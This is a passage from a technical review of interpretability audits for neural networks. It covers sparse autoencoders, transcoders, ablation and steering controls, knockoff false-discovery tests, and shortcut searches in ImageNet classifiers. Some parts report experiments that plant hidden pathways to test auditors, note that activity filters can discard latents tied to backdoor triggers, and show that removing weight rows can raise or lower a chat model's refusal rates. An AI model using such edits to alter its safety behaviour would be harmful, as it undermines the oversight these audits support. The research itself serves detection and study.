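ŷ_m = sum over layers l up to m of [W_dec(l→m) z_l]

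With cross-layer transcoders, a feature that persists through ten layers can appear once in the ranking instead of ten times. But they lose some accuracy and take a lot of computing time to train. When researchers replaced every feed-forward block of an 18-layer language model with its cross-layer reconstruction, the top prediction matched the original on only about 50% of prompts, according to Barez and colleagues. The match can be exact for a single prompt, but only with added error corrections and attention patterns fixed at their original values. Training a full set of transcoders for Gemma-2-9B took about 3,844 H100 GPU-hours. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, needed 17 hours on eight H100s for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Its transcoders typically explain 70–80% of the variance.

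In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The transcoders typically explained 89–95% of the variance. Replacing several blocks in a row can cause errors to accumulate, but classification accuracy held up when the researchers replaced only later layers, or only the summary token that represents the whole image.

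### Do trained dictionaries beat random ones?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual quality measures show that an SAE has found real features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common, so SAEs are especially likely to miss a cue that appears in only a few training images.

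The researchers then compared SAEs trained normally on Gemma-2-2B with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed random. The results below are for one design with 160 active latents per token. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, where 0.5 is chance. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

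| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept close to random starting values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Training does help, though often only slightly. Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained version was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. A language model also wrote a readable description of each latent, and another used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. These predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the one kept close to random, which is more worrying for an auditor than the other results.

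Directions kept close to their random starting values still have some room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the start. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, which lowers this maximum to about 0.3, probing accuracy was still 0.64 and the editing score was 0.68.

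Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the measures rather than a rejection of SAEs. A latent's contribution is still meaningful in an audit even if its direction is arbitrary, because removing any direction has a definite effect on the output. The results do cast doubt on the latent's label, because a clear description is weak evidence that the network uses that concept as a unit.

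### How many features to keep

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that between 10,700 and 31,100 latents received a nonzero score on each example. Keeping the top 1% would leave 107 to 311 latents, which is a lot for one person to inspect. Most audits therefore keep a fixed number. For example, the ImageNet studies keep five or ten per class, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing keep 100 latents.

A fixed number ignores how concentrated the contributions are. The auditor could instead keep features until they cover a chosen share of the total. In the hummingbird example, wings supply 57% of the positive contributions, and wings and feeder together supply 93%. A more direct check, which Arora and colleagues use, is to replace every feature off the list with its average and measure how much of the original output survives:

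faithfulness = (output with only the list − output with nothing) / (full output − output with nothing)

"Nothing" means every feature is at its average. A score near 1 means the listed features are enough to produce the output on these inputs.

A list can pass this check and still omit a shortcut that matters on a few images. Suppose a watermark adds 3.0 to the hummingbird logit on 5% of the images and nothing on the rest. Its average contribution is 0.15, so it ranks below foliage at 0.3, even though it adds more on the images where it appears than the wings do on average. A method from Ju and colleagues can catch such cases among a classifier's mistakes. For each misclassified image, they search for a small change to the activations that would restore the right label, and note the five neurons that change most. They then inspect neurons that make the top five on at least 3% of the images.

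Splitting can also push a shortcut below the cut-off. If a large dictionary divides the feeder's contribution of 1.5 equally among ten latents, each gets 0.15 and again ranks below foliage. Ranking groups of latents that have similar directions or tend to activate together would reduce this problem.

### False discoveries and decoy features

The more latents an auditor tests, the more irrelevant ones pass by chance. If an auditor screens two million latents with a test that has a 1% false-positive rate, about 20,000 irrelevant latents will pass. Even if the test also catches 100 latents that matter, 99.5% of the flagged latents will be false positives. Dividing a 5% significance level by two million would almost eliminate false positives, but a latent would then need a p-value below 0.000000025, and the test would miss many real effects.

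Keeping the top 100 contributions limits the length of the list but not the share of flukes in it. With a small sample of images, some of the two million latents will have high averages by chance. A compromise is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged latents that are false positives.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied a method of this kind, called knockoffs, to SAE latents. The method gives every latent a synthetic decoy and checks whether the latent predicts a label better than its decoy does. The test used 4,096 movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

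1. **Shorten the list.** Keep the 512 latents with the highest average activation, because the next step needs more sentences than latents.
2. **Make the decoys.** Generate a decoy for each latent without using the labels. The decoys imitate the correlations among the real latents.
3. **Let them compete.** Train one classifier to predict the label from all 512 latents and all 512 decoys, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
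4. **Compare each pair.** Subtract the size of the decoy's weight from the size of the latent's weight. Call the difference *W*.
5. **Set the threshold.** Choose the smallest *t* for which

(1 + number of pairs with W ≤ −t) / (number of pairs with W ≥ t) ≤ q

The target false discovery rate is *q*. A latent that adds no information about the label is as likely to score below its decoy as above it. The number of decoys that outscore their latents by at least *t* therefore estimates how many such latents outscore their decoys by at least *t*.

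With *q* set at 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 of the 512 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 decoys won by that margin. If the method's assumptions hold, on average no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false discoveries.

The method limits false alarms but not misses, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the latents examined carry no information relevant to the task. A useful latent can be missed because it overlaps with a stronger one. The guarantee on false alarms also depends on how well the decoys imitate the latents, and Enkhbayar generated the decoys from a bell-shaped distribution, while real latents are often exactly zero. The first step is also a problem for audits. It discards 98% of the dictionary based on activity, and a latent that responds only to a backdoor trigger would be among the first discarded.

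The larger limitation is that the test measures whether a latent tracks the label, not whether the model's output depends on it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that observed activations and outputs are generally not enough to establish that dependence. Two networks can match on every observed prompt but respond differently when someone moves the activations in a direction those prompts don't cover. In an example chosen for illustration, Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the latent that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four models, gradient-based estimates predicted the direction of such changes in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for correlation-based predictions.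 Decoys could help filter a list of latents, but they don't replace contribution scores.

### Showing a feature to a person

The simplest way to show a feature is to display the pictures or texts from the audited class that activate it most. At the last layer, sorting by activation gives the same order as sorting by contribution if the feature's weight for the class is positive. In earlier layers the two orders can differ, and sorting by contribution is better suited to finding what drives the output.

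A feature's strongest examples may not show what it does at ordinary activation levels. Its top ten images might show only feeders, while the next hundred show red flowers. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem in a check on CLIP by showing images at the 100th, 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of activation. Some trained latents looked clearer than random ones, but many remained ambiguous.

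Examples also don't show when a feature fails to respond. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts that activated SAE latents in GPT-2 and checked whether the same latents stayed active. In the largest dictionary, common latents stayed active about 96% of the time and rare ones 59%. Allowing more latents to be active at once improved reconstruction but made rare latents less reliable. A rare latent can therefore look coherent on its best examples but fail to activate when the same meaning is worded differently.

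For images, a heatmap can show where in each picture the feature is active, which helps when a photograph contains both a bird and a feeder. Like a saliency map, though, it shows only location. It is also coarse, because the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet typically has only a 7 × 7 grid. A bird's beak and the feeder it is drinking from can fall in the same cell.

A third option is to synthesise an image, usually by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to raise the feature's activation. This can reveal patterns that the auditor's dataset lacks, but the results are often abstract mixtures. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) adjusts the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels, which keeps the pictures realistic. It produces pairs of images, one that maximises a neuron's activation and one that minimises it. For a neuron that an earlier study had labelled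 as spurious for "fiddler crab", the pairs suggested that the neuron responds to sand. The method can't show anything that the generator can't produce, and a realistic picture may include details that don't affect the neuron.

### Showing the feature within the audited class

Because a neuron can respond to different things in different classes, its strongest examples overall may have nothing to do with the class under audit. Ju and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with class-conditional visualisation. Their method synthesises an image that maximises

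(similarity to the class name + ε) × (neuron activation + γ × class logit)

CLIP measures the similarity between the image and a text prompt naming the class. The constant *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the class influences the picture, and *ε* limits the effect of errors when CLIP represents the class poorly. The method then masks the parts of the image where the neuron is not active.

For the ResNet-18 neuron with three meanings, conditioning on "suspension bridge" or "fireboat" highlighted the diagonal lines, "manhole cover" or "saltshaker" highlighted the holes, and "orangutan" or "Maltese" (a dog breed) highlighted the faces. In a flower classifier, the method revealed a neuron that responded to watermarks in pictures of sweet peas.

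Ju and colleagues also asked people which of three visualisations was easiest to understand. Eight computer-vision practitioners chose the full method 80% of the time and ordinary synthesis without a class 4% of the time. Twenty non-practitioners chose the full method 43% of the time and a version without CLIP 40% of the time. The survey measured preference, not whether people understood the neuron correctly. An image optimised to look like the class may be easy to read simply because it looks like the class.

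Class-conditional images can mislead in several ways. Raising *γ* makes the class clearer but can lower the activation of the neuron the image is meant to explain. The synthesised images also activated neurons more strongly than real ones, with an average activation of 31 to 36, depending on the number of optimisation steps, compared with 25 for the top three real images. CLIP can add unrelated associations, as when a prompt for the class "cornet, horn, trumpet, trump" produced Donald Trump's face beside the instrument. The images were also hard to interpret for a classifier of Lego bricks, which CLIP has learned little about.

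Real examples from the audited class avoid these artefacts, but they don't show what the feature does in other classes. In hummingbird pictures, the component behind the feeder result might appear to respond only to feeders. An auditor who also looks at its strongest examples from other classes could notice that it responds to red flowers too.

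## Testing whether a flagged feature drives the output

A high contribution score is a prediction that removing the feature would lower the output. Both that prediction and the feature's name can be wrong. An auditor who says a feeder feature drives the "hummingbird" label is therefore stating a hypothesis, and testing it means changing something and measuring the output.

Guo and colleagues tested how large a change the gradient-based estimates can predict by steering four language models along SAE directions and comparing the measured effects with the predictions. For small steps, the two were almost identical. When they pushed a latent as far as its highest observed activation, the predictions still had the right sign for nearly all latents. At five times that distance, most predictions were off by more than half.

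### Needed or enough

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for the output. Steering and clamping, which holds the feature at a chosen value, test whether it is sufficient. In the hummingbird example, the feeder feature is sufficient but not necessary. Removing it lowers the margin over "bee" from 1.95 to 0.6, so the classifier still outputs "hummingbird". With wings and foliage set to zero and the feeder at its usual 1.5, the margin is 1.35, so the classifier also outputs "hummingbird" from the feeder alone.

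A harmful shortcut triggers the prediction even when the true object is absent, so whether the feature is sufficient for the prediction matters more than whether it is necessary. An auditor who only ablates the feeder feature on ordinary hummingbird pictures would see no labels change and might wrongly conclude that the feature is harmless.

Clamping is artificial because it sets one feature and ignores everything else that a feeder would activate. Real photographs of feeders without birds, which the ImageNet studies use, show whether the model makes the mistake in practice. But these photographs often contain other cues, such as red flowers growing near the feeder, so a wrong label doesn't prove that the flagged feature caused it. To test that, the auditor can ablate the feature on these photographs and check whether the wrong label goes away.

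### Comparing with random features

Almost any large change to a network affects its output, so the auditor needs to know what an arbitrary change of the same kind would do. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports testing 50 random directions per layer in a language model. Depending on the layer, 15–31% of them had a consistent effect on the generated text in at least four groups of test outputs. For the SAE latents selected for study, the figure was 74–79%. A consistent steering effect is therefore only moderate evidence that a feature is meaningful.

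The control features should come from the same layer and be active about as often and as strongly as the flagged ones. Matching on activity matters because most latents in a large dictionary are inactive on any given input, and ablating an inactive latent does nothing. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating 26 latents associated with self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B lowered the rate at which the model corrected itself under steering from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random latents matched on frequency and strength raised the rate slightly, to 4.2%. The effect is small, but the control makes it unlikely that ablating any 26 active latents would have produced it.

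### An audit of seven ranking methods

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used ablation to compare seven ways of ranking the rows of a language model's weight matrices. Each row produces one of a layer's output numbers. Three of the rankings came from attribution methods: LRP, integrated gradients, and a consensus of the two. The other four used average activation, weight size, weight size combined with activity (a method called Wanda), and random scores.

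For each ranking, the researchers set the lowest-ranked rows to zero, which should do little damage, and separately the highest-ranked rows, which should do a lot. They measured the damage by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. They also checked whether each ranking stayed the same when computed from 8 text samples instead of 128, since people often take such stability as a sign of reliability. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of rows set to zero. A stability of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

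| Ranking method | Stability | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows | Perplexity without the highest-ranked rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1.5 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.3 million |

The two most stable methods did worst. Removing the rows they ranked as unimportant made the model perform worse than picking tokens at random from its vocabulary of about 128,000. A ranking by average activation is easy to reproduce because the same rows are active on most text, but those rows are not necessarily the most important. The attribution methods were far better at finding dispensable rows in all five models tested, with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

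The second part of the audit is closer to class-conditional auditing. The researchers ranked rows by how much they pushed a model towards complying with harmful requests, compared with matched harmless ones, and then removed the top rows. On the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, removing rows chosen by attribution raised the refusal rate to 82–95% for requests about hate and crime, and the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. Removing rows chosen by average activation instead lowered refusals of hate requests from 49% to 12%.

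The researchers removed the same number of random rows from each layer to check that the particular rows mattered, not just their layers. They did this three times for each type of request, using the LRP ranking on one model.

| Type of request | Refusals after removing LRP's rows | Average after removing random rows from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult | 50% | 4% |
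| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

### Effects on other outputs

An effect can beat a random control and still not be specific to the audited output. The medical result in the table required removing 10% of the rows, which reduced the models' accuracy on a test of school mathematics to zero and lowered their accuracy on a broad knowledge test by about 45 percentage points. The random control shows that LRP's choice of rows mattered for refusal, but these rows clearly affected other abilities too. Removing far fewer rows for hate and crime still lowered mathematics accuracy by 22–34 points. On a harder test of unnecessary refusals, the rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

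An auditor can measure specificity by dividing the change in the audited output by the average size of the change in the others. In the hummingbird example, with "bee" as the only other class, removing the wings lowers the "hummingbird" logit by 2.4 and the "bee" logit by 1.8, a ratio of 1.3. For the feeder, the changes are 1.5 and 0.15, a ratio of 10. Both features affect "hummingbird", but only the feeder is specific to it. The ratio depends on the auditor's choice of other outputs, which should include close rivals as well as unrelated classes.

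### Backup features and redundancy

Ablation can miss an important feature if other features compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how removing one attention layer from a language model during factual recall caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to single attention heads and ordinary text, but found that the compensation was partial and noisy.

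Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts don't switch on after the ablation. They were already working against the removed part, and the ablation takes away what they were opposing. The researchers tested this on four chat models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed the signal from these core neurons in steps and measured the contribution of other units further along:

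contribution = own + γ × λ

Here *λ* is the strength of the core signal. It is 1 normally, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when the signal has the value for the opposite answer. *Own* is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core signal, and *γ* measures how the unit responds to that signal. A unit with negative *γ* is a counterweight.

Suppose a core neuron adds 4.0 to the margin, and a counterweight has *own* = 0.5 and *γ* = −1.5. The counterweight normally contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0. Ablating the core neuron raises that contribution to 0.5, so the margin drops by 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5. This understates the core neuron's direct effect by more than a third.

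Of the 81 units the researchers tested, 68 responded reliably to the core signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two strengths in between, with a median error of about 9% of each unit's range. But the researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the share of counterweights could be quite different among other units.

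The choice of SAE dictionary also affects whether a feature looks necessary. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated latents that stand for a single word. In 178 of 208 layer tests, this lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating random latents of similar strength. They also read a prediction directly from the same layer to check whether the word stayed near its old rank, which would suggest that other features also carried it. On Gemma-3-1B, the word stayed near its old rank for 91% of latents from one SAE family and 68% from another. An auditor who switches dictionaries should therefore repeat the ablations.

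Redundancy can also let different edits produce the same result. In the refusal experiments, Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% of rows chosen by LRP with the top 1% chosen by integrated gradients. The two lists shared only 3–6% of their rows, compared with about 0.5% for LRP and a random list, yet removing either set made the models refuse. This differs from the backup problem, where removing one set changes little. The researchers therefore say that each set is sufficient to install refusal, but do not claim that either is the mechanism. Similarly, two auditors could produce very different lists of features for the same fault, and both lists could pass a causal test.

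### Interventions outside the natural range

Setting a feature to zero can change its activation more than removing the object from the picture would. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5.0 on a picture with a feeder and 4.0 on a matching picture without one. On the *λ* scale, 5.0 is 1 and 4.0 is −1, so zero is at −9. Zeroing the feature lowers its activation five times as much as taking the feeder away would, to a value that may never have occurred in the network. Replacing the activation with its value from the matching picture avoids this problem.

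Even replacement values taken from real inputs can create unnatural combinations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius *r*. Taking one coordinate from the point (*r*, 0) and the other from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, 1.41*r* from the centre. They found that several common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if the shift doesn't affect later layers, but if the unusual activations reach a pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use, the intervention can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

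Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden pathways into four language models to test whether auditors could detect such cases. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, but some interventions activated them. Switching the pathways off showed the researchers exactly which successful interventions depended on them.

One way to detect successful edits that work through a hidden pathway is to hold each later neuron within its range on natural inputs that give the same output, and measure how much of the decision disappears. This check had an AUC of 0.82–1.00, where 0.5 is guessing, when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the AUC on the three larger models was 0.39–0.70. Measuring how far the edited activations lie from natural ones worked less well.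 On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures had an AUC of 0.21–0.46, as the successful edits that used a hidden pathway tended to look more natural than the others.

The risk was greatest for interventions trained to produce the desired answer. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of one such method's successes came mostly through planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. The rate was about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B on a verb-agreement task, but only for a trained intervention that had to avoid the directions the model normally uses. Simple ablations of a flagged feature are probably safer than these trained interventions, though checking for out-of-range neurons can't rule out unusual combinations.

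Testing the same intervention at a control location can also help rule out general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the same interventions at two neighbouring token positions. The interventions moved the activations about equally far from their original values at both positions, but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. General disruption would probably have had similar effects at both.

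### Latents that match a direction but never activate

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined a problem with the usual test of whether an SAE has found a feature, which is to check whether a latent's direction closely matches the feature's known direction. A close match doesn't guarantee that the latent will activate, because the encoder determines whether it does.

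Bal trained a small artificial network that represented 22 known features in 8 dimensions, then trained two SAEs on its activations. A latent matched a feature if their cosine similarity, ignoring sign, was at least 0.90. For each match, Bal presented the feature alone, ablated the matching latent and measured the output.

| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a close match | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
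| Close matches that never activated | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |

Ablating a latent that never activates has no effect. In an earlier run of the paper's poor SAE, 17 of the 22 best matches (77%) never activated, but these included weak matches. The poor SAE's recovery rate was only about 11%, so most of the 17 can't have met the 0.90 threshold. The figures in the table are a better guide to how often a close match fails.

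The two failures in the good SAE were nearly perfect matches, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998. In both cases, the network had stored two features as opposite ends of one direction, and the SAE had one latent for both. Latent activations can't be negative, so the latent activated for one feature and never for the other. Bal could still steer the second feature by pushing along the latent's direction with the sign reversed. In the two cases, that feature's output changed 203 and 310 times as much as the other outputs did on average. A feature can therefore fail the ablation test completely and still pass the steering test.

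This can affect an audit that scores latents by how far the model's activations extend along their directions, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing's does. A latent could get a large score on an input where it is inactive. Setting its activation to zero would then do nothing, although removing its whole direction from the model's activations might change the output. The auditor should check whether the latent is active before drawing a conclusion from the ablation.

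Evidence from real models is limited. Bal tested one layer of GPT-2 with 83 concepts and lowered the threshold to 0.5, because the concepts' true directions were unknown. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those seven latents never activated. The median specificity ratio for ablation was 1.6, compared with 134 for the good SAE in the artificial network.

### Blurring a region or suppressing a latent

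Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared changes to the picture with changes inside a classifier that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the classifier's last feature layer, which divides each picture into a 7 × 7 grid. Sharma then picked eight latents that responded to recognisable parts such as landing gear, cockpits and windows.

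For each latent, Sharma took the 50 patches of test pictures that activated it most. In one experiment, he blurred the 3 × 3 block around each patch and compared the effect with that of blurring a random block of the same picture. In the other, he set the latent to zero across the whole grid and compared the effect with that of zeroing a random latent. Sharma measured the effect of zeroing against a picture passed through the SAE with its latents unchanged, so that reconstruction errors wouldn't count as an effect.

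| Change | Drop in true-class logit | Drop in margin | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the latent's region | 4.50 | 4.91 | 22% |
| Blur a random region | 1.07 | 1.11 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the latent everywhere | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Suppress a random latent everywhere | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |

Blurring the region lowered the logit about 46 times as much as suppressing the latent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because blurring a 3 × 3 block removes every cue in it, while suppression removes only one latent. Still, the results show that a latent can identify an important part of the picture while contributing little to the logit itself. Deleting the landing-gear latent would barely change how the classifier uses landing gear.

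The classifier may store the same cue in several latents, or it may use other cues in the same region. Sharma's tests can't distinguish between these explanations, but suppressing groups of related latents could help.

The controls are also fairly weak. A random block may contain mostly sky, and a random latent is probably inactive on most pictures. The small effect of the chosen latents could therefore be typical of any active latent. Sharma picked the eight latents by hand because they looked clear, so they may not represent the rest of the dictionary.

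### A checklist

The table below lists the main tests for a flagged feature. The clamping and real-input tests matter most for ruling out a harmful shortcut, because redundancy can hide the feature's effect in an ablation. A feature that passes these tests could still be a shortcut that works only in combination with other cues.

The auditor also needs enough inputs. If a model makes no mistakes on 20 pictures that show only the cue, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 300 pictures, the upper limit is about 1%.

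| What to run | Control | Result that helps clear the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the feature activates on the audited inputs. If it doesn't, remove its whole direction instead. | Matching inputs without the cue | The feature is silent, and removing its direction has no effect |
| Ablate the feature, first alone and then together with related features | Equally many random features from the same layer, active about as often and as strongly | The output changes no more than with the random features |
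| Clamp the feature to values it reaches naturally, on inputs that don't produce the output | Matched random features, clamped in the same way | The output appears no more often than with the random features |
| Test real inputs that contain the cue but not the object | Similar inputs without the cue | The model gives the audited output no more often |
| Measure the effect on close rivals and unrelated outputs | The same measurements for matched random features | The feature affects the other outputs just as much, so it isn't specific to the audited one |

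## Finding shortcuts in ImageNet classifiers

Researchers have twice searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for shortcuts by ranking internal features. Both searches scored features at the last layer of a ResNet-50, where a logit splits exactly into contributions from individual features. The model was adversarially robust, meaning it was trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. Altering a picture to excite a neuron tends to produce recognisable shapes in a robust model, but mostly noise in an ordinary one.

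### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi started with 232 classes, chosen mainly because several models did especially well or badly on them. For each class, they selected the five neurons with the largest average contribution to it, which gave them 1,160 class-neuron pairs to judge.

For each pair, they displayed the five pictures that most activated the neuron among those the model assigned to the class. A heatmap on each picture showed where the neuron was active. They also altered the pictures to raise the neuron's activation, which helps when the heatmap is ambiguous. In one photograph of a cougar behind wires, the heatmap covered both the animal and the wires, but the altered picture showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

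For each pair, five crowd workers saw the pictures next to a description of the class and decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three chose a separate object or the background, the researchers counted the feature as spurious. This happened for 160 of the 1,160 pairs, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. Spurious features were more common at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, so the researchers would probably have found more if they had checked more features per class.

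Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the search to the other 768 classes. Across all 1,000 classes, 630 of the 5,000 features were spurious, and these were spread over 357 classes. One neuron, which probably detects mountains, was spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but a legitimate feature for "valley" and "volcano".

Five pictures are a small sample, so the researchers also asked workers whether the heatmaps highlighted the same thing on pictures with weaker activation. In the extended study, most workers agreed that the heatmaps did so for 96% of the proper features and 87% of the spurious ones. So for about one shortcut in eight, the name that fits the top five pictures may not fit the rest.

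### The masking test

Crowd workers can say that a neuron detects water, but not whether other classifiers depend on water. To test this, Singla and Feizi added noise to the part of the picture that a neuron's heatmap highlighted:

noisy picture = picture + σ × (random noise × mask)

The mask is the heatmap, with values from 0 to 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. They used noise instead of blacking out regions because ordinary classifiers aren't trained on pictures with black patches, so a drop in accuracy might just reflect that unfamiliarity.

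A classifier that relies on the object should lose a lot of accuracy when noise covers the object and little when it covers the surroundings. Singla and Feizi found that the two drops were about the same at every noise level in the four standard models they tested. For some classes, noise on the surroundings reduced accuracy more. ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drake (male duck) pictures. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, cut its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any core region, such as the head, cut it by at most 4.6.

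The two drops don't show that these models rely equally on objects and surroundings. The heatmaps are coarse, so a mask for the water can cover part of the duck. Noise on the head leaves the rest of the duck visible. The drops also come from partly different sets of pictures, because the researchers chose the pictures that activated each neuron most.

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) object that corrupting a region produces images unlike the model's training data, so they used unaltered photographs instead. For each class, they sorted the pictures by how strongly the spurious neurons responded, then compared a model's accuracy on the top and bottom pictures. For example, otters in water rank near the top and otters on land near the bottom. All 89 models they tested did worse overall on pictures where the spurious cues were weak. The gap varied between classes,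 but the same classes tended to have large gaps in every model, which suggests that the training data matter more than the training method.

In a few classes, accuracy was lower when the cue was present. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cues linked more strongly to another class, and note that many of these pictures had wrong labels or contained several objects.

The noise test and the photograph test give conflicting results for adversarially trained models. Singla and colleagues found that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to noise on spurious regions, while Wang and colleagues found that adversarially trained models had the smallest accuracy gaps. Neither test shows whether the spurious cue can trigger the label by itself, because the object is in every picture.

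### Class-wise neural PCA

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for harmful shortcuts, which trigger a class label even when the object is absent. They analyzed combinations of neurons rather than single neurons, and found these combinations with a class-wise principal component analysis they call neural PCA.

The method starts from the usual products. For one class, let *ψ_j(x)* be neuron *j*'s activation on picture *x* times its weight for the class. Subtracting each product's average over the training pictures of the class leaves the deviations:

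δ_j(x) = ψ_j(x) − average of ψ_j

Principal component analysis of the deviations gives as many perpendicular directions, *v₁*, *v₂* and so on, as there are neurons, each of length 1. The deviations can therefore be rebuilt exactly from their projections:

δ(x) = sum over components l of [(v_l · δ(x)) × v_l]

Now add up the entries on each side. On the left, the total is the picture's logit minus the average logit for the class. On the right, each component supplies its projection times the sum of the entries of its direction. Call that product *α_l(x)*:

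α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (v_l · δ(x))

logit(x) = average logit + sum over components l of α_l(x)

Each *α* is the component's contribution to the logit, measured from the class average.

In a made-up example with two neurons, the neurons' products on one picture exceed their averages by 0.5 and 2.0, so the logit is 2.5 above average. The first direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the second is (0.8, −0.6).

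| Component | Sum of entries | Projection | Contribution α |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.9 | 2.66 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 2.0 = −0.8 | −0.16 |
| Total | | | 2.50 |

The second component hardly affects the logit because its entries nearly cancel. A component can vary a lot between images and still have little effect on the label, so variance alone is a poor guide to which components to inspect.

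Subtracting the average makes the method good at finding cues that appear in only some of the pictures. A whole feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, and part of one in another 15%. Each group had its own component. A cue that appeared equally strongly in every picture would be subtracted along with the average and have no component. Singla and Feizi's ranking, by contrast, tends to favour cues that appear often, because it uses average contribution.

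### From 2,048 components to 322 shortcuts

Neuhaus and colleagues kept the 128 components with the most variance in each class. For each one, they started from a plain grey image and adjusted the pixels to raise *α*, within a limit on the total change. They then measured the model's confidence that the resulting image belonged to the class, and kept the ten components whose images produced the highest confidence.

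This step is meant to find harmful shortcuts. The optimisation raises only one component's contribution, so if the resulting image shows a feeder and no bird, but the classifier still confidently labels it "hummingbird", that suggests the feeder is enough to produce the label. Starting from a grey image also avoids a weakness of altering real photographs, which already contain the object.

A machine-learning researcher then looked at ten components per class. For each, the screen showed the synthetic image, the five training pictures with the highest *α*, and heatmaps for all six. The researcher marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

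- The synthetic image mainly showed something other than the class object.
- The five training pictures consistently contained that thing.
- The heatmaps were mostly off the class object.

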